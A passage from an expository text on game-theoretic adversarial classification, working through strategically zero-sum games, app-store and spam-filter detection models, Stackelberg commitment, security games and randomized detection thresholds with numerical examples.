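and detecting attack a improves her position by L(a) + M(a). Adding λU_A to this leaves a term in π(a), which disappears if

L(a) + M(a) = λ(G(a) + F(a)) for every a.

If there are at least two attacks and the defender can flag any set of them, the game can therefore pass the test only if her benefit from detecting an attack is the same multiple of the attacker's loss for every attack.

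The spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues meet this condition with λ = 0.1, even though the game is not zero-sum. Blocking a spam message lowered the spammer's utility by 20 and raised the defender's from −1 to 1, so the ratio of the defender's gain to the spammer's loss was 2 to 20 for every message.

### What carries over from the zero-sum game

Let V be the value of the zero-sum game. At every equilibrium u averages V, so the original utilities are

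U_A = (V + g)/λ and U_D = f − V,

with f and g averaged over the players' strategies.

If f is zero, the defender's utility is −V at every equilibrium. Her equilibrium strategy also maximizes her worst-case utility, so it guarantees her at least −V whatever the attacker's goals. The attacker's utility can still differ between equilibria because g can differ.

If f is not zero, the equilibrium strategies still carry over and remain interchangeable, but the guarantee may not carry over. Take the earlier game in which attack A is worth 3, attack B is worth 1 and the defender can check for only one of them. Suppose A also costs the attacker 1 to prepare, so that f(A) = −1 and f(B) = 0. If the defender checks for A with probability q, he gains 3(1 − q) − 1 on average from A and q from B. The two are equal at q = 1/2, down from 3/4, because the cost partly deters him from using A. He still uses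 A a quarter of the time, and she still loses 3/4 on average. But an attacker who does not mind the cost, or who got the tools for free, can use A every time and make her lose 3/2 on average. If she still checked for A three quarters of the time, no attacker could make her lose more than 3/4 on average.

The learner's equilibrium utility may not be unique either. Suppose she can't detect either of two attacks. The first is worth 1 to the attacker and costs him nothing, and the second is worth 2 and costs him 1. He nets 1 from either attack, so he is indifferent between them, but she loses 1 from the first and 2 from the second.

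*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives an example in which such a term also changes the outcome when one side commits first. The same paper cites the more reassuring result that one equilibrium is at least as good for both players as all the others. This holds because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so the players can combine the attacker's equilibrium strategy that has the highest average f with the defender's that has the highest average g.

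### Games that fail, and the general theory

A bank that faces two kinds of fraud can easily fail the test. The stolen card from the earlier example costs the bank $1,000 and earns the thief $20. Suppose the bank also loses $1,000 through a fraudulent transfer, of which the thief keeps $500 after paying people to move the money. If the bank detects either fraud in time, it loses nothing and the thief earns nothing. λ would have to be 50 for the card and 2 for the transfer. The bank cares equally about the two frauds while the thief much prefers transfers, and no rescaling of his utility removes that difference.

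The game would pass if the ratio were fixed. For example, if thieves always kept a tenth of what the bank lost, it would pass with λ = 10. Very small games can also pass with unequal ratios. If the bank could check only cards or only transfers, the game would pass with λ = 2,000/520. It fails once the bank can also check neither or both.

Moulin and Vial (1978) developed the general theory in *Strategically zero-sum games*. They call two games strategically equivalent if each player ranks their mixed strategies in the same order in both games, whatever the other player does. They proved that this happens only when each player's utility in one game is a positive multiple of that player's utility in the other, plus a term that depends only on the opponent's strategy. A game is strategically zero-sum if it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, and exactly these games pass the test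 above.

They also showed that when both players use all their actions at an equilibrium, the game is strategically zero-sum if and only if no mediator can improve on that equilibrium by sending the players coordinated recommendations.

Heyman and Gupta (2019) point out in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* that strategic equivalence is stricter than best-response equivalence. A player may rank two poor options differently in two games and still make the same best choice in both. A game that fails the test for strategic equivalence may therefore still have a zero-sum counterpart, but one is not guaranteed.

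For a game written out as a table, the test is quick. Pick two attacks a and a′ and two classifiers c and c′, and calculate

Δ = U(a, c) − U(a, c′) − U(a′, c) + U(a′, c′)

for each player. Any f and g cancel out of this expression, so λ can only be −Δ_D/Δ_A, provided Δ_A is not zero. It remains to check that λ is positive and that U_D + λU_A splits into f and g. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, turn this into an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. On a desktop computer it took 3.6 seconds on average for tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns.

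One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' scores look unrelated. Scissors against paper gives 10 to one player and 6 to the other, and paper against paper gives them 8 and 3 respectively. The algorithm finds λ = 2, and both players should still choose each action a third of the time.

Passing the test also matters when players learn by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the other's average behaviour so far. In general games these averages may never converge, but they approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games and, as Heyman and Gupta note, in every game that passes the test. The cycling that Dalvi and colleagues saw, with each side responding only to the other's latest move, therefore does not show that their game lacks an equilibrium.

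### An attacker who keeps his reward

A payoff table is impractical when the defender can flag any combination of behaviours, because just 20 behaviours allow more than a million classifiers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Lemonia Dritsoula, Patrick Loiseau and John Musacchio, solves a game of this kind exactly.

In their model the defender observes the behaviour of an agent, such as an app in an app store. The agent is an attacker with probability ρ and otherwise a normal user. Normal users show behaviour a with a known frequency n(a), while an attacker chooses his behaviour. Behaviour a earns him a reward R(a), which he keeps even when the defender detects him, and detection costs him D. Write c(a) = 1 if the classifier flags behaviour a and c(a) = 0 if it does not, and let H be the false-alarm cost. The utilities are

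U_A(a, c) = R(a) − D·c(a)

U_D(a, c) = −U_A(a, c) − w Σ n(b)c(b), with w = H(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The sum runs over all behaviours b. There are (1 − ρ)/ρ normal users for every attacker, so w is the defender's loss per attacker from flagging every normal user. Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's utility by ρ to put it on this per-attacker scale, which doesn't change the defender's choices.

Adding the two utilities leaves only the false-alarm term, which depends on the classifier alone. The game passes the test with λ = 1 and f = 0, so the defender has a unique equilibrium utility and a worst-case guarantee.

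Her choice among classifiers also simplifies to choosing one number per behaviour instead of a probability for each classifier. Both utilities depend on her mixed strategy only through π(a), the probability that she flags behaviour a. She can produce any set of detection probabilities by drawing a random number t between 0 and 1 and flagging every behaviour with π(a) ≥ t. For example, a behaviour with π(a) = 0.3 is flagged when t is at most 0.3, which happens 30% of the time.

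At equilibrium these numbers rise with the attacker's reward. Let z be his equilibrium utility. Every behaviour he uses must bring him exactly z, so R(a) − Dπ(a) = z, and a higher reward requires more detection. A behaviour that he never uses should go unflagged, as long as some normal users show it, because flagging it would catch nobody and cause false alarms. Its reward is then at most z, or he would use it. Together these give

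π(a) = max(0, (R(a) − z)/D).

Because π rises with R, flagging every behaviour with π(a) ≥ t means flagging every behaviour whose reward exceeds some threshold. The defender therefore needs only classifiers that flag behaviours above a reward threshold, which she picks at random. With |V| behaviours, at most |V| + 1 of the 2^|V| possible classifiers are of this kind, counting the one that flags nothing, so 20 behaviours give at most 21 out of 1,048,576.

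This result means that the optimal form of the classifier depends on the attacker's reward. Two behaviours that earn the attacker the same reward should face the same probability of detection, even if they look very different. Standard methods such as logistic regression separate past attacks from normal activity with a boundary of a fixed form, such as a straight line. If the attacker's reward does not follow that form, training the parameters better will not make the classifier optimal.

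### Solving the game

It remains to find z. The defender can hold the attacker to any utility she likes, within limits, but a lower one requires more flagging and more false alarms. She solves

minimise z + w Σ n(a)π(a)

subject to z ≥ R(a) − Dπ(a) and 0 ≤ π(a) ≤ 1 for every a.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and standard software solves it quickly. Dritsoula and colleagues write the program in terms of thresholds and give an algorithm that finds every equilibrium.

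This case can be solved almost by hand. Lowering z by a small amount reduces the defender's loss by that amount per attacker. To do so, she must raise π(a) by 1/D times that amount for every behaviour with a reward above z. This increases her loss from false alarms by w/D times that amount, multiplied by the share of normal users who show those behaviours. She lowers z until w/D times that share exceeds 1 or until she is already flagging the most rewarding behaviour every time.

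In the first case z is one of the rewards, and each threshold above it gets a probability equal to the step in reward divided by D:

probability of threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/D,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in rising order, and threshold rᵢ flags every reward of rᵢ or more. The remaining probability goes to flagging nothing.

The attacker's frequencies follow from the defender's indifference. If she flags behaviour a sometimes but not always, flagging it must gain her as much as it costs. Let α(a) be the probability that the attacker chooses behaviour a. Flagging it gains her Dα(a) per attacker and costs her w·n(a), so

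α(a) = w·n(a)/D.

The attacker uses only the behaviours that reward him most. He scales up the frequencies with which normal users choose these behaviours, except for the least rewarding one, which gets the remaining probability. His rewards determine which behaviours he uses, but how often he uses each depends on the defender's losses and gains.

### An example with three rewards

Suppose that apps show a few, many or constant advertisements, and that a malicious developer earns 1, 2 or 3 from them, respectively. The proportions of normal apps at these three levels are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. One app in five is malicious, so ρ = 0.2. Detection costs the developer D = 4 in future income, and each false alarm costs the store H = 2. There are four normal apps for every malicious one, so w = 8 and w/D = 2.

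The store can compare the utilities to which it might hold the developer:

| Developer's utility z | Detection probability for rewards 1, 2, 3 | False-alarm cost | Store's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 3.1 | −3.1 |

The store's utility is linear between these rows, so its best choice is z = 1. The store then never flags apps with few advertisements, flags apps with many advertisements with probability 1/4, and flags apps with constant advertisements with probability 1/2. To do this, it uses threshold 2 with probability 1/4, uses threshold 3 with probability 1/4, and flags nothing with probability 1/2.

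The developer chooses reward 2 with probability 8 × 0.25/4 = 0.5 and reward 3 with probability 8 × 0.15/4 = 0.3. That leaves 0.2 for reward 1.

Neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. The developer gets 1 − 0 = 1 from the first behaviour, 2 − 4 × 1/4 = 1 from the second and 3 − 4 × 1/2 = 1 from the third. The store gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 and loses 8 × 0.25 = 2 by flagging apps with many advertisements. It gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and loses 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 by flagging those with constant advertisements. It would gain only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and lose 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 by flagging the rest, so it does not flag them. The store's total utility is −2.1, of which −1 comes from the developer's payoff and −1.1 from false alarms. This equals −0.42 on the scale of a single app of unknown type.

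The store catches only 27.5% of malicious apps, and two of every three apps it flags are innocent. These would be poor results in a classifier benchmark, but no fixed rule does as well against a developer who knows the rule. If the store flagged only constant advertisements, the developer would switch to reward 2, and the store's payoff would be −3.2. The best fixed rule is to flag nothing, which gives a payoff of −3.

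If the false-alarm cost H rises from 2 to 2.4, the store's detection probabilities stay the same and the developer's frequencies change to 0.04, 0.6 and 0.36. The store stops flagging reward 2 only when H passes 2.5, and the developer's utility then jumps from 1 to 2. Dritsoula and colleagues find the same stepwise pattern in a simulation with 101 levels of attack, and conclude that an attacker needs only a rough estimate of the defender's false-alarm cost. At exactly 2.5, the store gets −2.375 whether it holds the developer to 1 or to 2, so its utility is the same at every equilibrium, but the developer's varies.

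The example can also show the effect of a nonzero f. Suppose constant advertisements harm the store's users by 10 but still earn the developer only 3. Detection comes too late to undo this harm, so the extra 7 depends only on the attack and the equilibrium strategies do not change. The store's equilibrium utility falls to −4.2. An attacker who wanted to harm the store and did not care about income could lower its utility to −9.1 by always choosing constant advertisements. The store could guarantee itself at least −7.2 by always flagging them.

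### A defender who treats all evasions alike

Suppose the store makes the usual assumption that the attacker values every evasion equally. Such an attacker could copy normal apps exactly, choosing the three behaviours with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Flagging any of these behaviours would then lose the store twice as much as it gained, since w/D = 2, so the store flags nothing.

A developer who wants money responds with constant advertisements every time. He earns 3 and leaves the store with −3, whereas the store would have got −2.1 if it had taken his rewards into account. The store considered every attack and knew how often normal apps show each behaviour, but it missed that some behaviours are more tempting to the developer and therefore more worth flagging.

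This is consistent with the worst-case guarantee for defenders who count errors. The store counted errors and expected every attack to get through, which is what happened. It was wrong to treat all attacks as equally harmful, because in this game its loss grows with the developer's reward.

The model can also help a defender decide what to measure. In another simulation by Dritsoula and colleagues, an intruder attacks a valuable server while scanning the network for other targets. The defender at first sees only how often he accesses the server. She then also sees a second signal, the share of his connection attempts that fail, which tends to be high for malicious scanners. Her utility rises while he does not know she uses it. Once he knows, most of the gain disappears, though she still does better than without the signal. A test on past attacks would therefore overstate the signal's value.

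### When detection takes the reward away

Dritsoula and colleagues discuss where their assumptions hold. They assume that the attacker keeps his reward when caught. This fits a malicious app that has already earned advertising money before the store removes it, but not spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. They also assume that detection lowers the attacker's utility by a fixed amount, whatever he did, and raises the defender's by the same amount. A tax fine does pass from the fraudster to the state, but it isn't fixed, since it usually grows with the sum he hid. Finally, they assume that both players know all the utilities.

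The spam case breaks the formulas above but not the equivalence. Suppose that a delivered message earns the spammer G(a) and costs the defender the same amount, and that a blocked one earns and costs nothing. Apart from false alarms the game is zero-sum, so it still passes with λ = 1 and f = 0. The same reasoning as before gives

π(a) = max(0, 1 − z/G(a)) and α(a) = w·n(a)/G(a),

where the second formula again applies to behaviours that the defender flags sometimes but not always. Detection still rises with the gain, so thresholds on the gain still suffice. But the attacker no longer copies normal frequencies. He uses a valuable attack less often than they would suggest, because detecting it is worth more to the defender.

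With gains of 1, 2 and 3 and the other numbers as before, the defender flags only the most valuable attack, and does so a third of the time. The attacker uses that attack with probability 0.4 and the middle one with probability 0.6. The attacker gets 2 instead of 1, and the defender gets −2.4 instead of −2.1. Losing a gain of 3 is a milder punishment than losing 4 in future income, so the defender gets less deterrence for each false alarm.

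Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, solve a much more general version of the game. They let the attacker's utilities from missed and from detected attacks be any two functions of the attack, and let the false-alarm cost vary with the behaviour the defender flags. They consider the 2017 assumption that the attacker always keeps his reward to be unreasonable for bank fraud. In their model the defender's gain is still the attacker's loss whether or not the attack is detected, so adding the false-alarm term to the attacker's utility gives a zero-sum game without changing his choices. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore still a worst-case strategy. They extend this to several attacker types, which relaxes the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's utility. The result also holds if the attacker receives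 only a fixed fraction of what a bank loses, as the test allows through λ, but it does not carry over automatically if that fraction varies from one fraud to another.

### Many observations of one attacker

So far the defender has judged each behaviour on its own. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) lets her see a long series of observations from one source before she decides. Normal users draw their observations from a fixed distribution p, while the attacker picks another distribution q from a set and incurs an attack cost k(q). His utility is the probability that she misses him minus this cost, and she minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. The two utilities add up to −k(q) minus the false-alarm term, so the game passes the test with f not zero. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that, as the number of observations n grows, the attacker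 settles on the distribution with the lowest attack cost, q*, even if others are harder to detect. With enough data she catches him almost regardless of his choice, so only the attack cost still matters to him. Her errors shrink exponentially, at the same rate as if she had known she was testing p against q*. In a numerical example, normal users toss heads half the time and the attacker's lowest-cost coin lands heads 80% of the time. The errors then shrink roughly as e^(−0.054n), or more than 200-fold for every 100 tosses. The proof requires normal behaviour to lie far enough from everything the attacker can choose. A second example doesn't meet this condition. The attacker can use coins that land heads anywhere from 60% to 90% of the time, and the 90% coin has the lowest attack cost. The 60% coin is close enough to normal to justify its higher attack cost, and the errors shrink at a rate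 of about 0.032 instead of the 0.111 that the lowest-cost coin alone would imply.

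## When the two sides' interests are not opposed: Nash equilibrium and commitment

A game with no zero-sum counterpart still has a Nash equilibrium, at least if each side has finitely many actions and may randomise. It may have several, and each side's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another.

Suppose a company emails advertising to customers who half want it, and the email provider can run a lenient or a strict filter. The company does best by sending few messages under a lenient filter, because more would annoy its customers, and many under a strict filter, because little gets through. The provider prefers to be lenient if the company sends few messages and strict if it sends many. Each cell lists the company's utility first and the provider's second.

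| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Few messages | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Many messages | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Few messages with a lenient filter is an equilibrium, and so is many messages with a strict one, but both sides are better off in the first. The strategies also aren't interchangeable, because if each side plays its part in a different equilibrium, one of them gets a payoff of 0, less than it would get in either equilibrium. The provider's worst-case strategy is the strict filter, which guarantees her a payoff of 1 and also gives the company a reason to keep sending many messages.

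If the provider can announce a lenient filter and stick to it, the company sends few messages and the provider gets a utility of 3. Commitment can help even when there is only one equilibrium, as in an example from Korzhyk and colleagues. The first player's utility is again listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Bottom gives the first player 1 less than Top whatever the second player does. Without commitment she therefore plays Top, he plays Left, and she gets 1. If she commits to a coin toss between Top and Bottom, Left and Right each give him 1/2 on average. If he then picks Right, she gets 2.5 on average, and she can ensure that he does by committing to play Bottom slightly more than half the time. She gains because the commitment binds her to sometimes play Bottom, which is never in her interest once he has chosen.

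Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the player who commits gets at least as much as in the Nash equilibria of the same game. The basic reason is that she can always commit to her Nash strategy. But she must be able to commit to probabilities, because in the earlier game with two attacks, a defender who announces a fixed check misses every attack.

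### Spam filtering as a prediction game

Brückner and colleagues study a game in which the spammer and the filter choose at the same time. The filter gives each email x a score w·x, a weighted sum of its features, and flags positive scores as spam. The attack turns the training emails x₁, …, xₙ into x₁′, …, xₙ′. A single player stands for all senders, including the legitimate ones. Both sides minimise costs, so their utilities are the negatives of these:

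−U_D(a, c) = Σ dᵢ ℓ_D(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ_D/2) ‖w‖²

−U_A(a, c) = Σ gᵢ ℓ_A(w·xᵢ′) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The true class yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The weights dᵢ and gᵢ measure how much email i matters to the defender and to the senders, respectively. The last term of the first line is a regulariser, which penalises large weights w to keep the filter from fitting noise in the training data. The last term of the second line is the attack cost, which grows with the square of the distance the senders move their emails.

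In one version, both sides use the logistic loss, with ℓ_D = log(1 + e^(−yz)) and ℓ_A = log(1 + e^z) for an email with score z and true class y. The senders' loss rises with the score whatever the class, so both sides want a low score on legitimate mail and their interests conflict only on spam.

The game has at least one equilibrium in which neither side randomises if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalty terms are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set. A spammer who wants low scores can easily meet the convexity condition, but one who wants to maximise the filter's loss can meet it only if that loss is linear, because the negative of any other convex loss is not convex.

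Uniqueness is harder to prove. Brückner and Scheffer published a proof in 2009, but their later co-author Kanzow found a mistake in it. The proof concerned a matrix that records how each side's incentive to adjust its own choice varies with both sides' choices. They wrote this matrix as the sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and inferred that the same held for the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. Even eigenvalues with positive real parts would not have been enough, because the proof needed the matrix to be positive definite, which is a stronger condition when the matrix isn't symmetric.

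The corrected theorem guarantees a single equilibrium under three further conditions:

- The two losses have the same curvature at every score, as the two logistic losses do.
- The penalties are large enough. In the logistic game with equal weights on all emails, ρ_D·ρ_A ≥ 1 suffices.
- Either the two sides weight the emails identically, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on the changes to the others.

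With large penalties, neither side's best response moves much when the other side changes its choice, so only one pair of choices can be mutual best responses. If changing his emails carries little penalty for the spammer, ρ_A is small, and the defender needs a larger ρ_D. The second condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests with random starting points, the algorithms still reached the same equilibrium when ρ_D·ρ_A was a quarter of the bound. At smaller values, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

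### What the equilibrium filter gains

Brückner and colleagues tested these filters on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

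In the first comparison they simulated the spammer, who either changed nothing or played his equilibrium strategy. These are the average scores on the emails of a commercial provider:

| | Ordinary logistic regression | Equilibrium logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer changes nothing | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Spammer plays his equilibrium strategy | 0.912 | 0.925 |

Here the equilibrium filter loses 0.033 if the spammer is passive and gains 0.013 if he is active, so it helps on average only if he is active more than about 70% of the time. The balance is much better on a collection from public mailing lists, where the filter loses 0.003 if he is passive and gains 0.018 if he is active.

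The second comparison tested the filters against real spammers. Brückner and colleagues split the later emails of each collection into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, scored significantly higher than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and significantly lower in 2. Against an SVM that prepares for the worst possible deletion of up to 25 words per spam message, it scored significantly higher in 57 and significantly lower in 3. The last result suggests that worst-case filters are too pessimistic, but the simulated spammers also differed, because the worst-case spammer could only delete words, whereas the equilibrium spammer also added them.

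These results are limited evidence about attacker utility. Brückner and colleagues had no data on what individual emails were worth, so they weighted them all equally. They also could not estimate ρ_A, the size of the attack cost, from recent emails, because changing it hardly affected the filter's score on them, so they fixed it at a value that had generally worked well. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter. The methods performed about equally on the collection that covered only a few months, which gave spammers little time to adapt.

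### When the spammer sees the filter

Spammers can probe a filter before they write their messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, keep the same two cost functions but let the defender commit first. She solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over w the largest −U_D(a, c) over all a in A(w),

where A(w) is the set of attacks that minimise −U_A(a, c) against the filter with weights w.

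The attacker may have several equally good responses to the defender's choice, and her loss may depend on which one he picks. Brückner and Scheffer assume that he picks the worst one for her, while in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium he picks the best one for her. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that such ties can give the side that commits an interval of possible utilities, though in all but exceptional games the interval is a single number.

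Two-level problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem reduces this one to a single level. Once w is fixed, the attacker can treat each email separately. Setting the derivative of his cost to zero gives

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n·gᵢ/ρ_A) ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ′),

where ℓ_A′ is the slope of his loss. He moves every email in the direction that lowers its score fastest, and a single number τᵢ says how far. Even if an email has hundreds of thousands of features, the defender has to keep track of only that number. The altered email scores w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², so she solves

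minimise over w and τ₁, …, τₙ: Σ dᵢ ℓ_D(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_D/2) ‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ = −(n·gᵢ/ρ_A) ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²) for every i.

Ties no longer matter, because the squared attack cost makes one set of features strictly best for each email, and the filter gives the same score to all emails that share those features. The theorem requires that the attacker's loss be convex and smooth, and that he can reach any combination of features. The second condition is only roughly true of emails, since a word is either in a message or not. The single-level problem still isn't convex, so standard software may find only a local optimum.

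The solution is easiest to see when the attacker's loss is the score itself, ℓ_A(z) = z. The slope is then 1, and with equal weights every email's score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. The defender trains an ordinary SVM, except that she requires spam to clear the threshold by a wider margin than legitimate mail. Large weights hurt her because they make the same change to an email lower its score more.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on the same four collections. The logistic version beat an ordinary SVM in 69 of 80 comparisons and lost 6. It won 48 and lost 9 against a version that assumes the attacker wants to maximise the filter's loss. This result is more relevant here because both filters allow for a spammer who sees them and differ mainly in what they assume he wants. The logistic version won 16 and lost 14 against the equilibrium filter, which assumes simultaneous moves. On these emails,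 the assumption about the spammer's goal mattered much more than the order of moves.

### Exact solutions with squared losses

Later work found a version of the game in which the defender can compute the global optimum. She predicts a number with w·x, and the attacker wants the prediction to be close to his own target z. Both have squared losses, so he chooses x′ to minimise

(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²,

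where γ sets his attack cost. His best response moves her prediction to

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

With α = 1, the attacker moves the model's prediction halfway to his target. If the model would otherwise value a house at $200,000 and the owner wants $300,000, the valuation ends up at $250,000.

Minimising the squared error of this fraction is not a convex problem. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) turned it into a convex one, first as a semidefinite program and then as a second-order cone program, which is easier to solve. A year later, *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) found a change of variables that makes the prediction linear. Let

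v = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and s = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The manipulated prediction is then (√γ/2)(v·x) + (1 + s)z/2, and the definition of α becomes ‖v‖² + s² = 1. The defender therefore solves an ordinary least-squares problem, except that her variables must lie on a sphere. Algorithms can find the global optimum of such problems.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest solver, which alternates between solving a linear system and rescaling the result to length 1. The system's matrix never changes, so the solver does the slow part of the computation only once. On sparse data with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 for the best earlier spherical method and 342 for the cone program. With 90,000 examples, the earlier spherical method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds to the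 new solver's 9.0. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Li and Liu, which bounds the estimation error of the spherical method under assumptions about how the data are generated.

The speed comes from restrictive assumptions. The attacker has a target number for every example, faces no detection cost and cannot choose not to attack, and the defender's predictor must be linear. A homeowner who wants a particular valuation fits this model better than a fraudster who risks losing an account.

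### The same detection probabilities with half the loss

Commitment can still help in a game that passes the equivalence test. This happens in the app store game when few, many and constant advertisements earn the developer 1, 2 and 3 but cause the store losses of 1, 2 and 10. As before, the extra loss of 7 from constant advertisements does not change the Nash strategies. The store flags the three behaviours with probabilities 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and malicious developers choose them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

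Each detection is still worth 4 to the store. Its utility from a malicious app, before false alarms, is

- few advertisements: −1
- many advertisements: −2 + 4 × 1/4 = −1
- constant advertisements: −10 + 4 × 1/2 = −8.

Weighted by the developer's probabilities, this comes to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−8) = −3.1. False alarms subtract another 8 × (0.25 × 1/4 + 0.15 × 1/2) = 1.1, so the store gets −4.2.

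Suppose instead that the store announces its detection probabilities and raises the one for constant advertisements from 0.5 to 0.51. The developer then expects 3 − 4 × 0.51 = 0.96 from constant advertisements and still gets 1 from either of the other behaviours, so he gives up constant advertisements. The store gets −1 from either of his remaining choices, and false alarms reduce its payoff by a further 1.1 + 8 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 1.112, leaving −2.112. With a smaller increase, it can get as close to −2.1 as it likes. No announcement does better than that, because reducing the developer's payoff below 1 would require flagging apps with few advertisements, which make up 60% of normal apps.

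The whole improvement comes from the announcement. If the store secretly raised the probability to 0.51, the developer would still use constant advertisements 30% of the time. The store would gain 4 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.012 from extra detections and lose 8 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.012 from extra false alarms, so it would still get −4.2. Without commitment, the developer can't give up constant advertisements at equilibrium, because the store would then stop flagging them and he would start using them again.

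Commitment has value here because the extra harm, f(a), depends on the attack. If f is zero, U_D = g(c) − λU_A, so all of the attacker's best responses to a classifier give the defender the same utility. She then gains nothing by steering him from one best response to another, and commitment gets her no more than the Nash equilibrium.

### Security games

The store would have used almost the same detection probabilities with or without commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their security games, in which the defender has a limited number of guards. If a target is attacked, having guarded it must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the amounts can differ from target to target. Most such games therefore fail the equivalence test, which requires a fixed ratio between the defender's gain and the attacker's loss.

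Their proof compensates for the missing ratio by adjusting the attacker's probabilities. The defender's gain from guarding a target is the probability of an attack there times the difference a guard makes to her payoff if the attack happens. Suppose guarding one target helps her twice as much, relative to the attacker's loss, as guarding another. Doubling the probability of an attack on the first target and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 has the same effect on her ranking of strategies as that larger benefit. So every equilibrium of the security game corresponds to an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, with the same strategy for the defender and a reweighted one for the attacker.

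The defender's Nash strategies are therefore exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available utility. The correspondence also explains why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in these games. The attacker gets the same utility at every equilibrium, but the defender may not. In one example, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always guard the first of two targets, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. She gets 1 in the equilibrium where he always attacks the guarded target, and 2/3 in the one where he attacks it two thirds of the time.

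Every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if, in addition, a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The defender can then use her Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single road, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete round trips.

In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, commitment raises the defender's payoff from −2 to about 9.5. Her one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker has no interest in the second pair. Without commitment, the guard always covers the first pair and the attacker strikes target 2. If she commits to covering each pair half the time, targets 1 and 2 become equally attractive to the attacker, and she can steer him to target 1, where an attack harms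 her less. The guard then spends half the time on targets that nobody attacks, which makes sense only if the attacker sees this and believes it will continue. In most of the randomly generated games that Korzhyk and colleagues tested without the condition, the defender's strategies with and without commitment still coincided. The strategies often differed when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

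These theorems do not cover most classifiers. In a security game, the defender has a fixed number of guards and no penalty for using them. A classifier has no fixed limit on how many inputs it can flag, but flagging more produces more false alarms.

### Randomising a threshold

Intrusion detection produces these false alarms. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. He gains more by guessing faster, but the defender investigates any rate above her threshold. If she fixes the threshold, he guesses at the highest rate it allows.

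Randomising the threshold makes high attack rates risky for the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gains 10 from the highest rate that evades the high threshold and 4 from the highest rate that evades the low one, and that he loses 2 if detected. If the defender uses the low threshold with probability q, the higher rate brings him 10(1 − q) − 2q on average, while the lower rate always evades detection and brings him 4. The two are equal at q = 1/2. If she uses the low threshold slightly more than half the time, he always chooses the lower rate, and she avoids almost half the false alarms that a permanently low threshold would cause.

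In the model of Lisý and colleagues, the attacker gets a reward r(a) if his attack passes and loses a fixed amount if it is detected. The defender loses from both missed attacks and false alarms, and she also faces attackers who never adapt. If her loss from a missed attack is proportional to his reward, his fixed loss from detection generally makes the game fail the equivalence test, so Nash and Stackelberg strategies can differ.

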